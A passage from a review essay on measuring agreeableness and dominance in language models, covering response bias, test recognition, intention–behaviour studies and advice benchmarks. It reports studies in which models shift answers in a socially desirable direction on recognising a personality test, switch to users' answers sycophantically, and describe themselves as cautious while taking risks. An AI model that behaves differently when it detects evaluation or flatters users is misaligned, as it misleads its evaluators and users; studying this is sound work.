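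Larger open models had slightly less bias, but the correlations between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count were weak, ranging from −0.14 to −0.25, and none was statistically significant. With 46 models, a correlation has to reach about −0.29 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so these results don't rule out a modest benefit from size.

The proprietary models were significantly less biased than the open models on agreeableness (p = .007), and their median bias on that trait matched that of people. On extraversion, their median bias was about twice the human figure. The agreeableness comparison somewhat understates the models' bias relative to people's, because random noise in one person's answers inflates the estimated bias, while a model at temperature 0 has no sampling noise. Averaging over many people removes that noise, and both the open and the proprietary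 models were more biased than this average person.

Models may still differ in ways that questionnaires miss. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten instruction-tuned models rate over 100,000 words on qualities such as morality and emotional intensity. They separated each model's overall bias from its particular reactions to individual words. Those reactions accounted for 16.9 percent of the variation on average, but only 4.8 percent for pleasantness, which is probably the quality closest to warmth. A model's reactions on one quality helped predict its reactions on others. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether these differences predict behavior.

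### How item choice can manufacture a profile

Meyer and colleagues use the term response orthogonality for the proportion of items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions. A questionnaire with equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items is fully orthogonal, and one with only forward-keyed items isn't orthogonal at all.

The response model shows how much this matters. If a share p of the items is reverse-keyed, the usual score, calculated after recoding those items, is:

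score = θ + (1 − 2p) × b

The table applies this to the model that answers 4 to everything, which has a trait level of 3 and a bias of 1.

| Test | Reverse-keyed items | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed items only | 0% | 4.0 |
| BFI openness scale | 20% | 3.6 |
| BFI agreeableness scale | 44% | 3.1 |
| Balanced scale | 50% | 3.0 |
| Reverse-keyed items only | 100% | 2.0 |

The choice of items can therefore determine the model's profile. With forward-keyed items for agreeableness and reverse-keyed items for neuroticism, this model scores 4 on agreeableness and 2 on neuroticism, so it looks kind and calm. With reverse-keyed items for agreeableness and forward-keyed items for neuroticism, the same answers make it look hostile and anxious.

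Real models showed the same instability. Meyer and colleagues scored every model twice on the scales that allow it, once from the forward-keyed items and once from the reverse-keyed ones. The study's index of bias, which determines the gap between the two profiles, was 0.09 for the average person. It averaged 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.48 for the open ones.

Bias also makes a one-sided test look reliable, because it raises or lowers all of a model's answers together. The researchers compared 29 scales and tasks, the five from the IPIP-NEO and 24 on risk-taking. On those with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items had an average correlation of 0.61, and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced ones, the average correlation was about zero and alpha was negative. The larger the share of reverse-keyed items, the less consistent the models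 looked (r = −0.95). This relationship was much weaker for people (r = −0.41).

This means that a high alpha on a forward-keyed questionnaire is almost no evidence of a trait in a language model. The finding doesn't directly refute Serapio-García and colleagues' claim of valid measurement, because their high alphas came from one model playing many characters on nearly balanced scales.

Multiple-choice tasks have the same problem when the high-trait option always has the same label. A model that tends to choose B will look like a risk-taker if B is always the risky gamble. TRAIT guards against this by arranging the options in two ways, and circumplex scoring partly guards against a uniform bias on rating scales.

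Reversing the answer scale for every item didn't help, because a model that prefers one end of the scale then tends to give the opposite answer on all of them. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing it on half the items instead, which would be easy, but nobody has tested this yet. They also checked whether models misread negated statements, and found that leaving out the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation barely changed the correlations.

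### Applying the split to a base model and its assistant

All 56 models were instruction-tuned, so the study can't show how post-training changed them. Its main result is also about differences between assistants, which can come mostly from a bias toward one end of the scale even if every assistant is more agreeable than its base model.

Suppose post-training raised every model's true agreeableness from 3.0 to about 3.8, with a standard deviation of 0.1 among the assistants. If their biases had a standard deviation of 0.5, bias would account for 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.01), or 96 percent, of the variation in their scores. Ranking the assistants by these scores would be pointless, even though all of them would have become about 0.8 points more agreeable.

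The models' estimated scores on all five traits clustered near the midpoint, which is some evidence that assistants don't describe themselves as extremely agreeable when they see one item at a time. But without estimates for the base models, these scores can't show whether instruction tuning changed how the models describe themselves.

Researchers could test for a change by applying Meyer and colleagues' formulas to both models in a pair. In this invented example, two assistants share a base model.

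| Model | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Trait | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Assistant that became more agreeable | 4.2 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| Assistant that came to prefer high numbers | 4.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

A test with only forward-keyed items would give both assistants a score of 4.2 and show the same one-point rise, but their answers to the reverse-keyed items differ.

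A real test would give the IPIP-NEO to many matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, using the same plain-text prompts and reading the answers from the token probabilities. Meyer and colleagues already used token probabilities in some of their checks, and Meta and Google have published base versions of several of the models that Meyer and colleagues tested. The test would calculate the change in trait and the change in bias for each pair, average them over about two dozen wordings, and check whether the trait rose consistently across pairs. The same calculation on the ten assertiveness items would be a rough test for dominance.

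In a base model, a trait estimate of 3 may only mean that the model's answers don't depend on the items. Putting a description of an unkind person before the items would help check this, because an estimate that stays at 3 would show that the model isn't using the text it is given.

Some base models may well fail this check. In the census survey by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, base models' answers barely depended on the question. Instruction-tuned models' answers varied much more from question to question, but these models preferred the option labeled "A" about as strongly as the base models did. Post-training seems to have made the models more responsive to the questions without removing this preference.

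The BFI's agreeableness scale has five forward-keyed and four reverse-keyed items, so a change in uniform bias moves the score by only one ninth as much. Bias on a five-point scale can change by at most 4 points (from answering 1 throughout to answering 5 throughout), which would move this score by 0.44. In the four matched pairs that Song and colleagues tested, agreeableness rose by 0.76 and 0.90 in the two Gemma models, too much for a uniform bias to explain. It rose by 0.24 and 0.34 in the Qwen models. For bias alone to produce those rises, it would have to change by 2.2 and 3.1 points, which is possible but implausible.

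I think this rules out the simplest version of the objection, at least for that scale. But a bias that isn't uniform, such as a preference for flattering answers, could still explain all the rises.

### Whether the bias is acquiescence

Some of the 56 models leaned toward high numbers and others toward low ones. Each model's direction was stable, especially across scales from the same questionnaire. Sycophancy, the tendency to please users, should push all the models toward acquiescence, which is survey researchers' term for the habit of agreeing with any statement. Meyer and colleagues therefore conclude that sycophancy doesn't explain the bias, and they leave its cause open.

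Older results are also mixed. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) reworded survey questions to include phrases such as "wouldn't you agree". This made the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 slightly more likely to agree and the 13-billion-parameter version clearly less likely.

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) ran a much larger test with yes/no questions. Five instruction-tuned models answered questions about legal texts, such as whether a contract clause was valid. In the neutral version, the models chose between "valid" and "void". Other versions used the questions "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

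Braun concludes that the models were biased toward the word "no" in English, whether it expressed agreement or disagreement. The counts don't support this well. For the "disagree" question, Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose "void" in the neutral version, but answering "no" to that question means that the clause is valid. A better comparison treats the two questions as reverse-keyed items. A consistent respondent says "no" to "Do you agree?" exactly as often as "yes" to "Do you disagree?", so half of all answers across the two questions should be "yes".

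| Model | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | "Yes" across both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 41% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 58% | 22% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25% | 47% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62% | 8% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 43% | 49% |

By this measure, four of the five models leaned toward "yes" in English, and GPT-4o had almost no bias. The comparison has its own weakness, because a model that overlooks the "dis" in "disagree" also skews the result. The safest conclusion from Braun's data is that question format changes the answers a great deal. For GPT-4o, the plain yes/no question produced 70 percent more answers rejecting the first option than the neutral version did.

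Newer models still have this problem. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports extreme preferences for "yes" in some current models and for "no" in others, including reasoning models. A study of post-training therefore needs to measure each model's bias separately, because no single correction for acquiescence would suit both models in every pair.

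### Showing more items at once

Social desirability is harder to separate from agreeableness than a preference for high numbers is. In Meyer and colleagues' calculation, answers that make the model look good raise the trait estimate without changing the bias estimate, just as real agreeableness would.

*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland et al., 2024, later published in *PNAS Nexus*) measured social desirability bias by giving models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a new conversation for each batch. A single item gives little sign that it belongs to a personality test, but a batch of 20 makes this obvious. Because the items were the same in both cases, a stable trait should have produced the same score.

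GPT-4's agreeableness score rose from 3.64 with one item per prompt to 4.41 with 20. That increase of 0.77 points is 1.20 standard deviations of human scores. Extraversion rose by 0.73 and neuroticism fell by 0.85, so all three scores moved in the socially desirable direction. The next table gives the average shift across the five traits for several models when the number of items per prompt rose from one to ten.

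| Model | Average shift, points | In human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 1.06 |

Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to models recognizing the test. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. A longer batch also gives a model more of its own answers to stay consistent with, which could shift its scores even if it didn't recognize the test. But telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test, even with only one item in the prompt, moved its scores about as much as showing it five items together, which is good evidence that recognition matters.

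Changing the order of the items, paraphrasing them and varying the temperature made little difference, but reverse-coding the items had a larger effect. One version of the questionnaire had only positively worded items, and another had every item reversed by a negation. GPT-4's average shift was 0.76 points on the positive version and 0.37 on the reversed one.

Scores on the reversed version still moved in the desirable direction with larger batches, so acquiescence can't fully explain the shift, though it may contribute. If larger batches had only made the model readier to agree, most of those scores would have moved in the undesirable direction. Averaging the two versions cancels a uniform tendency to agree and leaves a shift of about 0.57 points, three quarters of the shift on the positive version. That figure is rough because models also handle negated statements unreliably.

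A jump of 0.77 points is larger than the average rise of 0.56 from post-training in the four matched pairs, although the questionnaires differ. The number of items shown at once can therefore affect scores as much as the training that researchers want to study. Researchers need to use the same batch size for both models in a pair, but this isn't enough for a fair comparison if only the assistant reacts to being tested.

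Salecha and colleagues didn't compare base models with the assistants trained from them, so the origin of the effect is uncertain. In Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), an interview about the study, Johannes Eichstaedt suggests that the behavior was in the models' training data and that human feedback then encouraged it. Aadesh Salecha thinks the effect is hard to trace to one phase of training.

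Researchers could settle this by giving a base model and the assistant trained from it the items one at a time, then in batches of 20, and comparing how much each model's scores increase. If agreeableness rose by 0.8 in the assistant and by 0.1 in the base model, post-training would have added 0.7 points of sensitivity to the test. Scores from single items would then be the better measure of a change in default agreeableness, though not a perfect one, since many BFI items make their trait obvious even on their own.

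### Faking good and faking bad

Psychologists measure how easily people can distort a test by asking them to take it twice, first answering honestly and then trying to make the best possible impression. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, did the same with nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 characters with known Big Five profiles.

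On ordinary rating scales, the instruction to make a good impression raised agreeableness, extraversion, conscientiousness and openness and lowered neuroticism in every model. All 45 shifts (five traits in each of nine models) were significant and comparable in size to those in studies of people given similar instructions.

The researchers then put the same 60 statements into 30 pairs. The statements in each pair were about equally desirable but measured different traits, and the model had to say which was more accurate. One pair sets "Accept people as they are" against "Enjoy hearing new ideas", and another sets "Contradict others" against "Am not interested in abstract ideas". Because it has to choose between them, a model can't look good by agreeing with every attractive statement. With this format, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant.

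Scores from the pairs matched the characters' intended profiles less closely than scores from the ratings did, although most correlations were still 0.50 or higher. The smaller number of answers (30 comparisons instead of 60 ratings) may explain part of the difference.

Paired statements look promising for a before-and-after test of agreeableness, because they limit flattery and yea-saying. But the statistical model that turns choices into scores needs many varied respondents. Okada and colleagues created them with character descriptions, which the base models in the PaLM and Llama 2 tests mostly failed to use. The inventory also can't measure dominance, because its extraversion statements are about parties, friends and conversation, and none is about taking charge.

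Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, come closer to measuring dominance. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2, TRAIT's Dark Triad questions, which include a narcissism scale that partly covers dominance.

In the baseline condition, the prompt told the model that its answers were private and that nobody would judge them. In another condition, the prompt said the model was being assessed for a job at a psychological treatment center. It didn't tell the model how to answer, but most models scored lower on narcissism and Machiavellianism than at baseline. Most scored higher when the job was a senior leadership position that involved decisions harmful to employees. Situational questions like TRAIT's therefore don't prevent this kind of distortion.

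Explicit instructions had a far larger effect. When the prompt for the leadership job told the models to project "a ruthless strategic profile", narcissism and Machiavellianism rose by more than 70 percentage points in most of them. The rise in narcissism was roughly twice the drop that supervised fine-tuning produced in Tulu 2. The low scores of current assistants are evidently a default that a sentence in the prompt can reverse, and post-training hasn't removed their ability to recommend domineering behavior.

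"Faking" may be the wrong word, because a person who fakes a test conceals how they ordinarily behave, while a model told to appear ruthless may only be following its instructions. The leadership prompt also called for ruthlessness, which combines dominance with coldness, and the study reports no separate score for the dominance questions. It therefore can't show whether the models would have taken charge more readily if the prompt had described a firm and kind leader.

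## Specific intentions and broad traits as predictors of behavior

Even a score without response bias is useful only if it predicts what a model does. Han and colleagues found that Big Five scores mostly don't. But broad traits predict single actions weakly in people too, so the problem could be the models or the questionnaire. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tried to find out which by asking models about the exact behavior that the next task would measure.

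When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, models' stated intentions predicted their behavior about as well as people's do, while Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. Most models' intentions no longer predicted their behavior when the task came in a new conversation. A more specific questionnaire therefore only partly solves the problem of predicting behavior.

### From intention to action

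The specific questions come from the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed to explain single actions. According to the theory, people do what they intend to do, to the extent that they control the action. Their intention depends on their attitude (whether the action seems good), the subjective norm (whether other people seem to expect it), and perceived behavioral control (how easy it seems).

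Questions meant to predict an action have to match it closely. *Theory of planned behavior* (Ajzen, 1991) gives the example of donating money to the Red Cross. To predict these donations, a researcher should ask about donating money to the Red Cross, not about donating in general or helping the Red Cross.

Kocielnik and colleagues wrote 13 items of this kind for each task, each rated from 1 to 7. One item for a moral dilemma task begins "I intend to follow independent judgement consistently when answering moral dilemmas". In contrast, one agreeableness item from the BFI is "has a forgiving nature", which has no obvious bearing on whether a model will change its answer when a user disagrees.

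In people, specific intentions predict behavior much better than broad traits do. Armitage and Conner (2001), in *Efficacy of the Theory of Planned Behaviour*, combined 48 tests and found an average correlation of 0.47 between intention and behavior. Correlations between a broad trait and a specific behavior rarely exceed 0.20, according to research that Kocielnik and colleagues cite. Intention therefore explains about 22 percent of the variance in behavior, and a broad trait rarely more than 4 percent.

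Most of the studies in the review measured behavior by self-report. Intention and perceived control together correlated at 0.55 with self-reported behavior, but at 0.44 with behavior that researchers observed or took from records. The benchmark for traits is low partly because general attitudes correlate more strongly with broad patterns of behavior than with particular acts, as *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior* (2021) explains. A fair test of agreeableness would average many kinds of trusting, kind and yielding behavior, whereas this study compares the trait with one task at a time.

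### Three factors, eleven models

The study uses 11 instruction-tuned models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and the same four tasks as Han and colleagues (a card game, moral dilemmas, confidence ratings and a test of implicit bias). It varies three things:

- **The questionnaire.** Models answered either the planned-behavior items or the 44-item BFI.
- **The conversation.** The task either followed the questionnaire in the same conversation or came in a separate one.
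- **The source of variation.** Runs differed either in temperature, random seed and system prompt (27 combinations) or in persona (30 short descriptions, such as "A former Olympic discus thrower").

Each planned-behavior questionnaire had two versions, each describing a different policy. For the dilemmas, one version asked about independent judgment and the other about deferring to the user when uncertain. The researchers scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the model's behavior matched the policy in the questionnaire. With 27 combinations and two policies, each model had about 54 pairs of a rating and a match score. The main result is the correlation between the ratings and the match scores.

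With this design, a high correlation may reflect only the difference between the two questionnaires. Suppose a model rates its intention to judge independently at 6 on the first questionnaire, then keeps 95 percent of its answers, a match of 0.95. On the second, it rates its intention to defer at 3, then switches 40 percent of its answers, a match of 0.40. The correlation across all runs will be strongly positive, even if the small differences between runs with the same questionnaire are pure noise.

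### Results in the same conversation

The average correlation was 0.40 across the three tasks where the model can choose its behavior, a group that excludes implicit bias. That average combines intention with one other part of the theory for each task. Intention alone correlated with behavior at 0.56 on the confidence ratings, 0.47 on the dilemmas and 0.22 on the card game, an average of about 0.43.

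On the dilemmas and the confidence ratings, the observations formed two clusters, one for each policy, much as in the invented example. The researchers also paired runs with the same settings to test whether a larger difference in intention between the two policies went with a larger difference in behavior. It didn't on the dilemmas, where the correlation was −0.02, but on the card game the correlation rose to 0.46. The card game therefore gives the best evidence that the strength of an intention matters, although its main result was the weakest. This test doesn't work for the confidence ratings because the two policies there aren't opposites.

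Implicit bias had a correlation of −0.59. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected a negative result because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. The scoring suggests a simpler explanation. Models endorsed the unbiased policy but sorted words along stereotyped lines whichever policy the questionnaire had described. Their behavior therefore matched the policy they endorsed less, which makes the correlation negative even without suppression.

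Models also differed widely. The average correlation over all four tasks was 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and 0.72 for Qwen3 235B, but −0.11 for Phi-4 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both Claude models had correlations below −0.9 on implicit bias. Without that task, Haiku's average would be about 0.90 and Sonnet's about −0.37, so Sonnet still tended to act against its stated intentions, especially on the confidence ratings (−0.73).

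### The Big Five and agreeableness

The researchers tested two Big Five traits per task in each model, which gave 88 correlations. Three were significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance, and only one of those was in the expected direction. On the three voluntary tasks, the better predictor of the two traits had an average correlation of 0.06 or 0.07.

Agreeableness was tested against two behaviors:

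| Behavior | Expected relationship | Correlation in the expected direction | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching to the user's answer | More agreeable, more switching | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Implicit bias | More agreeable, less bias | −0.09 | −0.21 to 0.04 |

The interval for switching just includes 0.20, which is usually the strongest relationship found between a broad trait and behavior in people. The result is therefore compatible with either no relationship or one as strong as is typical in people.

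Agreeableness also had little chance to predict anything, because a model's score hardly varied. Its standard deviation within a model was 0.13 points on the five-point scale, and even that variation was mostly noise. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire with the same settings in another conversation, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.07. Unreliable scores weaken a correlation by a known amount:

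observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of behavior)

With a reliability of 0.07 for the score and perfectly reliable behavior, a true correlation of 0.20 would show up as 0.05.

Kocielnik and colleagues argue that noise can't explain the Big Five's failure, because Cronbach's alpha was acceptable. For agreeableness, it averaged 0.61 across parameter settings and 0.79 across personas. But the models saw all 44 items at once, so a model that began a run by describing itself as slightly kinder could continue to do so. Its answers would then be consistent within each run, even if they varied between runs.

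The comparison between the questionnaires is also uneven. The planned-behavior items name the behavior and come in two versions written to produce different answers, while the BFI is the same every time. The researchers acknowledge this asymmetry and defend it on the grounds that naming the behavior is what they wanted to test. Still, at most part of the gap between 0.40 and 0.06 can count as evidence that models lack broad traits.

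### What survives in a new conversation

In the separate condition, the model did the task without seeing the questionnaire first. The table shows which part of the theory best predicted behavior on each task. The last column shows the correlation between a model's behavior in the two conditions.

| Task | Predictor | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
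| Confidence ratings | Attitude | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Moral dilemmas | Intention | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | Intention | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | Intention | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The average over the three voluntary tasks falls from about 0.47 to 0.21. The lower figure is the right one to compare with the human figure, because Armitage and Conner included only studies that measured behavior after the intention, often much later. The claim that models reach the human level depends on comparing people's later behavior with answers that a model gives while the questionnaire is still in its context.

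Even the remaining correlation of 0.53 for confidence ratings comes mostly from three models. Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 235B and Claude 4.5 Haiku had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, while seven of the others were at 0.15 or below. Across all tasks, only Haiku (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66) still had a clearly positive average. Qwen3 235B, which had the second-highest average in the same conversation, fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

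The problem is clearest in the dilemmas, where the questionnaires changed the behavior they were supposed to predict. Models switched to the user's answer 55 percent of the time with no questionnaire in the conversation, 43 percent of the time after the questionnaire about deferring, and almost never after the one about independent judgment.

The BFI had a similar effect, although it never mentions dilemmas or users' opinions. Models that had just completed it switched only 17 percent of the time. They also turned over more cards, an average of 13.2 compared with 8.9. The experiment doesn't show whether the questions, the model's own answers or the longer conversation caused this. But anyone who gives a model a personality test and then checks its sycophancy in the same conversation may badly underestimate how often it gives in to users.

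### A shared cause or a visible answer

A model's answers can match its behavior for two reasons. The first is that something in the model's weights influences both. For example, a model that training has made cautious might describe itself as cautious and also turn over few cards, even if it does the two in separate conversations. The second is that the model reads its earlier answer and acts consistently with it, in which case the match disappears when that answer is removed from the conversation.

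A model's questionnaire answers may correlate with its behavior because training shaped both, or because the model can see its answers and acts consistently with them. Testing both in one conversation can't distinguish these explanations, but using separate conversations rules out the second. On the dilemmas, the correlation disappeared when the questionnaire was in a separate conversation. The correlations for confidence ratings and implicit bias remained, and Kocielnik and colleagues interpret them as signs of a shared cause in training.

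That interpretation is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish it. A stable questionnaire preference and an unrelated stable habit would also produce a correlation that persists in a new conversation, positive if they happen to match and negative if they don't. Implicit bias may be an example, since the models' sorting barely changed between conditions. A persistent correlation shows that the answers and the behavior are both repeatable, which is necessary for a shared cause but not sufficient to show one.

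Personas were a further test because a described character could act as a shared cause in both conversations. They made the answers more repeatable, raising the correlation between the two conversations from 0.53 to 0.67 for intention scores and from 0.07 to 0.17 for agreeableness. But they didn't restore the link with behavior, which went from −0.07 to 0.09 on the dilemmas and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 on confidence ratings. No model that had failed with the parameter settings succeeded with personas. The personas mostly described jobs and hobbies, so they are a weak test of whether a strongly agreeable or domineering character would carry over.

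In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, the same group (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) later looked for a shared cause of self-reports and behavior inside the network. They added fixed patterns to the internal activity of four open chat models, each with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, while the models answered questionnaires and while they played risk-taking games. Patterns derived from descriptions of traits changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and the behavior in none of 40. Patterns derived from the model's own choices in a game changed behavior in all 16 tests but had weak and inconsistent effects on the answers. Combining the two kinds could often make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks.

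This is good evidence that self-description and risk-taking are largely separate in these models. However, it covers only one kind of behavior, and the trait patterns included low agreeableness only as part of a wider risk-taking profile. It still shows that a change inside a model can make it describe itself as more or less agreeable without a matching change in its behavior. Post-training could be such a change.

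### Whether scores rank models correctly

All the correlations so far compare runs of the same model, so they can't show whether a model with a higher agreeableness score behaves more agreeably than a model with a lower one. A model could give in more often in the runs where it rates itself as more agreeable, and still give in less often than another model with a lower score. This matters when comparing a base model with its assistant version, because that comparison depends on whether the scores rank different models correctly.

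Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports are useful for choosing between models, but their evidence is thin. In the same conversation, models with stronger average intentions matched the policy better on all three voluntary tasks, but the relationship was significant only for the card game. In separate conversations, the reported slopes are 0.00 for three of the four tasks. The scoring may explain this, because a model that matches one policy 80 percent of the time matches its opposite 20 percent of the time, so every model averages 50 percent. For agreeableness and switching, the slope across 11 models was −0.27 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.92 to 0.38, so agreeable models could give in much less than others or somewhat more.

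Contreras tested rankings directly, using 25 models and the questionnaire written around habits peculiar to language models. Contreras compared the questionnaire scores with human ratings of samples of the models' replies. The average correlation was 0.09. It was −0.10 for deference, which here means staying within the request and withholding judgment, and 0.10 for boldness, which includes being confident and opinionated. Only verbosity had a much higher correlation, at 0.40, and even its interval included zero. The result for deference is less conclusive than it looks because the human ratings of that trait weren't very reliable.

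### Predicting the effect of post-training

A questionnaire score is useful for deployment only if it predicts how an assistant behaves in ordinary conversations, without the questionnaire. A rise in agreeableness after post-training doesn't show this by itself, and neither would a rise in a more specific intention score.

To test this, researchers could take many matched pairs and ask both models in each pair about particular behaviors, such as telling a user that a plan is a mistake (for compliance) or recommending one option when asked to choose (for dominance). They would measure the same behaviors in separate conversations, subtract each base model's results from its assistant's, and check whether pairs with larger changes in score also had larger changes in behavior. If the true correlation between the changes were 0.47, about 33 pairs would give an 80 percent chance of detecting it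 at the usual 5 percent level. A correlation of 0.20 would require about 194 pairs. The matched-pair studies of agreeableness have mostly had between four and six pairs.

Items about specific intentions would no longer measure agreeableness as a whole, and writing them requires knowing in advance which behavior matters. Once the behavior is known, it may be easier to measure it directly. Kocielnik and colleagues spent about $200 on model access for their main experiment, which included running all four behavioral tasks on all 11 models.

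## Assertive advice and cooperation between agents

People mostly use assistants to get advice or carry out tasks, so a useful personality score should predict what a model recommends and how it acts as an agent. Assertiveness is the trait nearest to dominance, and in 25 models, self-reports of it poorly predicted the advice they gave. Telling an agent to be agreeable usually makes it more cooperative, but hardly any studies test whether an agent's agreeableness score predicts its behavior without that instruction. No published study appears to test this for both a base model and its instruction-tuned assistant.

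### From a questionnaire item to a piece of advice

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR, a test developed mainly at Google Research that turns questionnaire items on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into requests for advice. The assertiveness items come from two 1970s questionnaires, the Rathus Assertiveness Schedule and Gambrill and Richey's Assertion Inventory. These items cover challenging authority and setting firm boundaries, which fit dominance well, but also admitting fault and initiating social contact, which fit it less well.

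The researchers rewrote 260 statements as general policies for giving advice. They dropped statements about abilities or reflexes, such as sweating when anxious, which left 155. Google's Gemini 3 then wrote 16 scenarios for each remaining statement. Each scenario is a situational judgment test, a short dilemma with one action that follows the statement and one that goes against it. Three people checked every scenario, and 2,262 passed. Judging from the number of human ratings, roughly 500 of these concern assertiveness.

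In STAR's format, the assertiveness item "I am quick to express an opinion" would become something like "I recommend that a person should be quick to express an opinion". This removes an ambiguity, because an opinionated assistant could either press its own view on the user or encourage the user to speak up, and STAR tests only whether it encourages the user.

A published example shows the remaining steps, although the paper doesn't say which trait it tests. A user learns that a colleague is spreading lies about their work and wants to confront the colleague at once, but people in the office dislike conflict and the boss may see a confrontation as unprofessional. If the scenario is treated as an assertiveness item, confronting the colleague is the assertive action and letting it go is the unassertive one. Eighty percent of the people who judged the scenario preferred confrontation, but Gemini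 3 Flash recommended letting it go.

To score a model, the researchers sample 20 replies to each scenario, and another model matches each reply to one of the two actions. The trait-positive rate is the share of replies that recommend the action expressing the trait. Two comparisons with people follow:

gap = |human rate − model rate|

same direction if (human rate − 0.5) × (model rate − 0.5) > 0

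If Gemini recommended letting it go in all 20 replies, its rate would be 0 and the gap would be 0.8. The second calculation would give 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15, and the negative sign would mean that Gemini leaned the opposite way from the human majority.

This example also shows that assertiveness is hard to isolate. The user feels "a strong urge" to act immediately, so advice to confront the colleague could just as well count as impulsive.

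### Self-reported assertiveness and the advice models give

Taubenfeld and colleagues also asked the models how far they agreed with the statements themselves. They compared these ratings with the models' advice on scenarios where less than 70 percent of people agreed. They left out the clearer cases because a model that generally favors speaking up may still advise against it when it would obviously do harm.

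Across the four traits, models that rated themselves higher on a trait often did not rank higher on the matching behavior. The text gives no separate coefficient for assertiveness, so the strength of any relationship for that trait is uncertain. Within each model, advice did not consistently follow the statements the model agreed with most. For several traits, the relationship was negative.

In the paper's most striking example, every model rated its own impulsiveness below 4 on a seven-point scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the midpoint of the rating scale doesn't correspond to recommending the impulsive action 50 percent of the time. The comparison uses scenarios chosen because people split fairly evenly on them, so even people who consider themselves cautious would often pick the impulsive action.

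The failure to rank models correctly is better evidence, but the models may have given advice too similar for any questionnaire score to rank them well. When people were evenly divided, replies from the same model agreed with each other more than 91 percent of the time on average. Replies from ten models of different families agreed at least 83 percent of the time.

STAR would also be hard to use on the small open models that make up most matched pairs. On scenarios where at least 80 percent of people agreed, models with fewer than 25 billion parameters often did only slightly better than chance at matching the majority. If such a model's assertiveness rate changed after post-training, the model could have become better at reading situations without favoring assertiveness any more or less.

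### Recommending assertiveness and being assertive

Recommending assertiveness to a user differs from being assertive toward them. Suppose a user asks whether to refuse unpaid overtime. An assistant could tentatively recommend assertiveness ("You might consider saying no, if you feel comfortable") or forcefully recommend submission ("Do what your manager tells you"). STAR would score the first reply as assertive and the second as unassertive, but people would probably judge the assistant to be more dominant in the second.

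The prompt also prevents a behavior that could reveal the model's own dominance. It limits the reply to two sentences and forbids the model to recommend both actions or neither. Taubenfeld and colleagues added this rule because most models otherwise tended to say that both options were possible. The rule is sensible for a test of advice, but a test of dominance also needs to measure how readily a model commits to one course of action.

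STAR is therefore a useful measure of whether an assistant encourages people to stand up for themselves. It provides little evidence about whether post-training makes the assistant more deferential, and it does not compare a base model with its assistant.

### Agreeableness in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Agents also have to deal with other agents, whose interests may conflict with theirs. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

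In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the opponent followed one of five fixed strategies. The table shows what two simple policies would earn, assuming the random opponent cooperates half the time.

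| Opponent | Total from always cooperating | Total from always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 50 |
| Always defects | 0 | 10 |
| Chooses at random | 15 on average | 30 on average |
| Tit for tat: cooperates first, then copies the last move | 30 | 14 |
| Grim trigger: cooperates until the first defection, then always defects | 30 | 14 |

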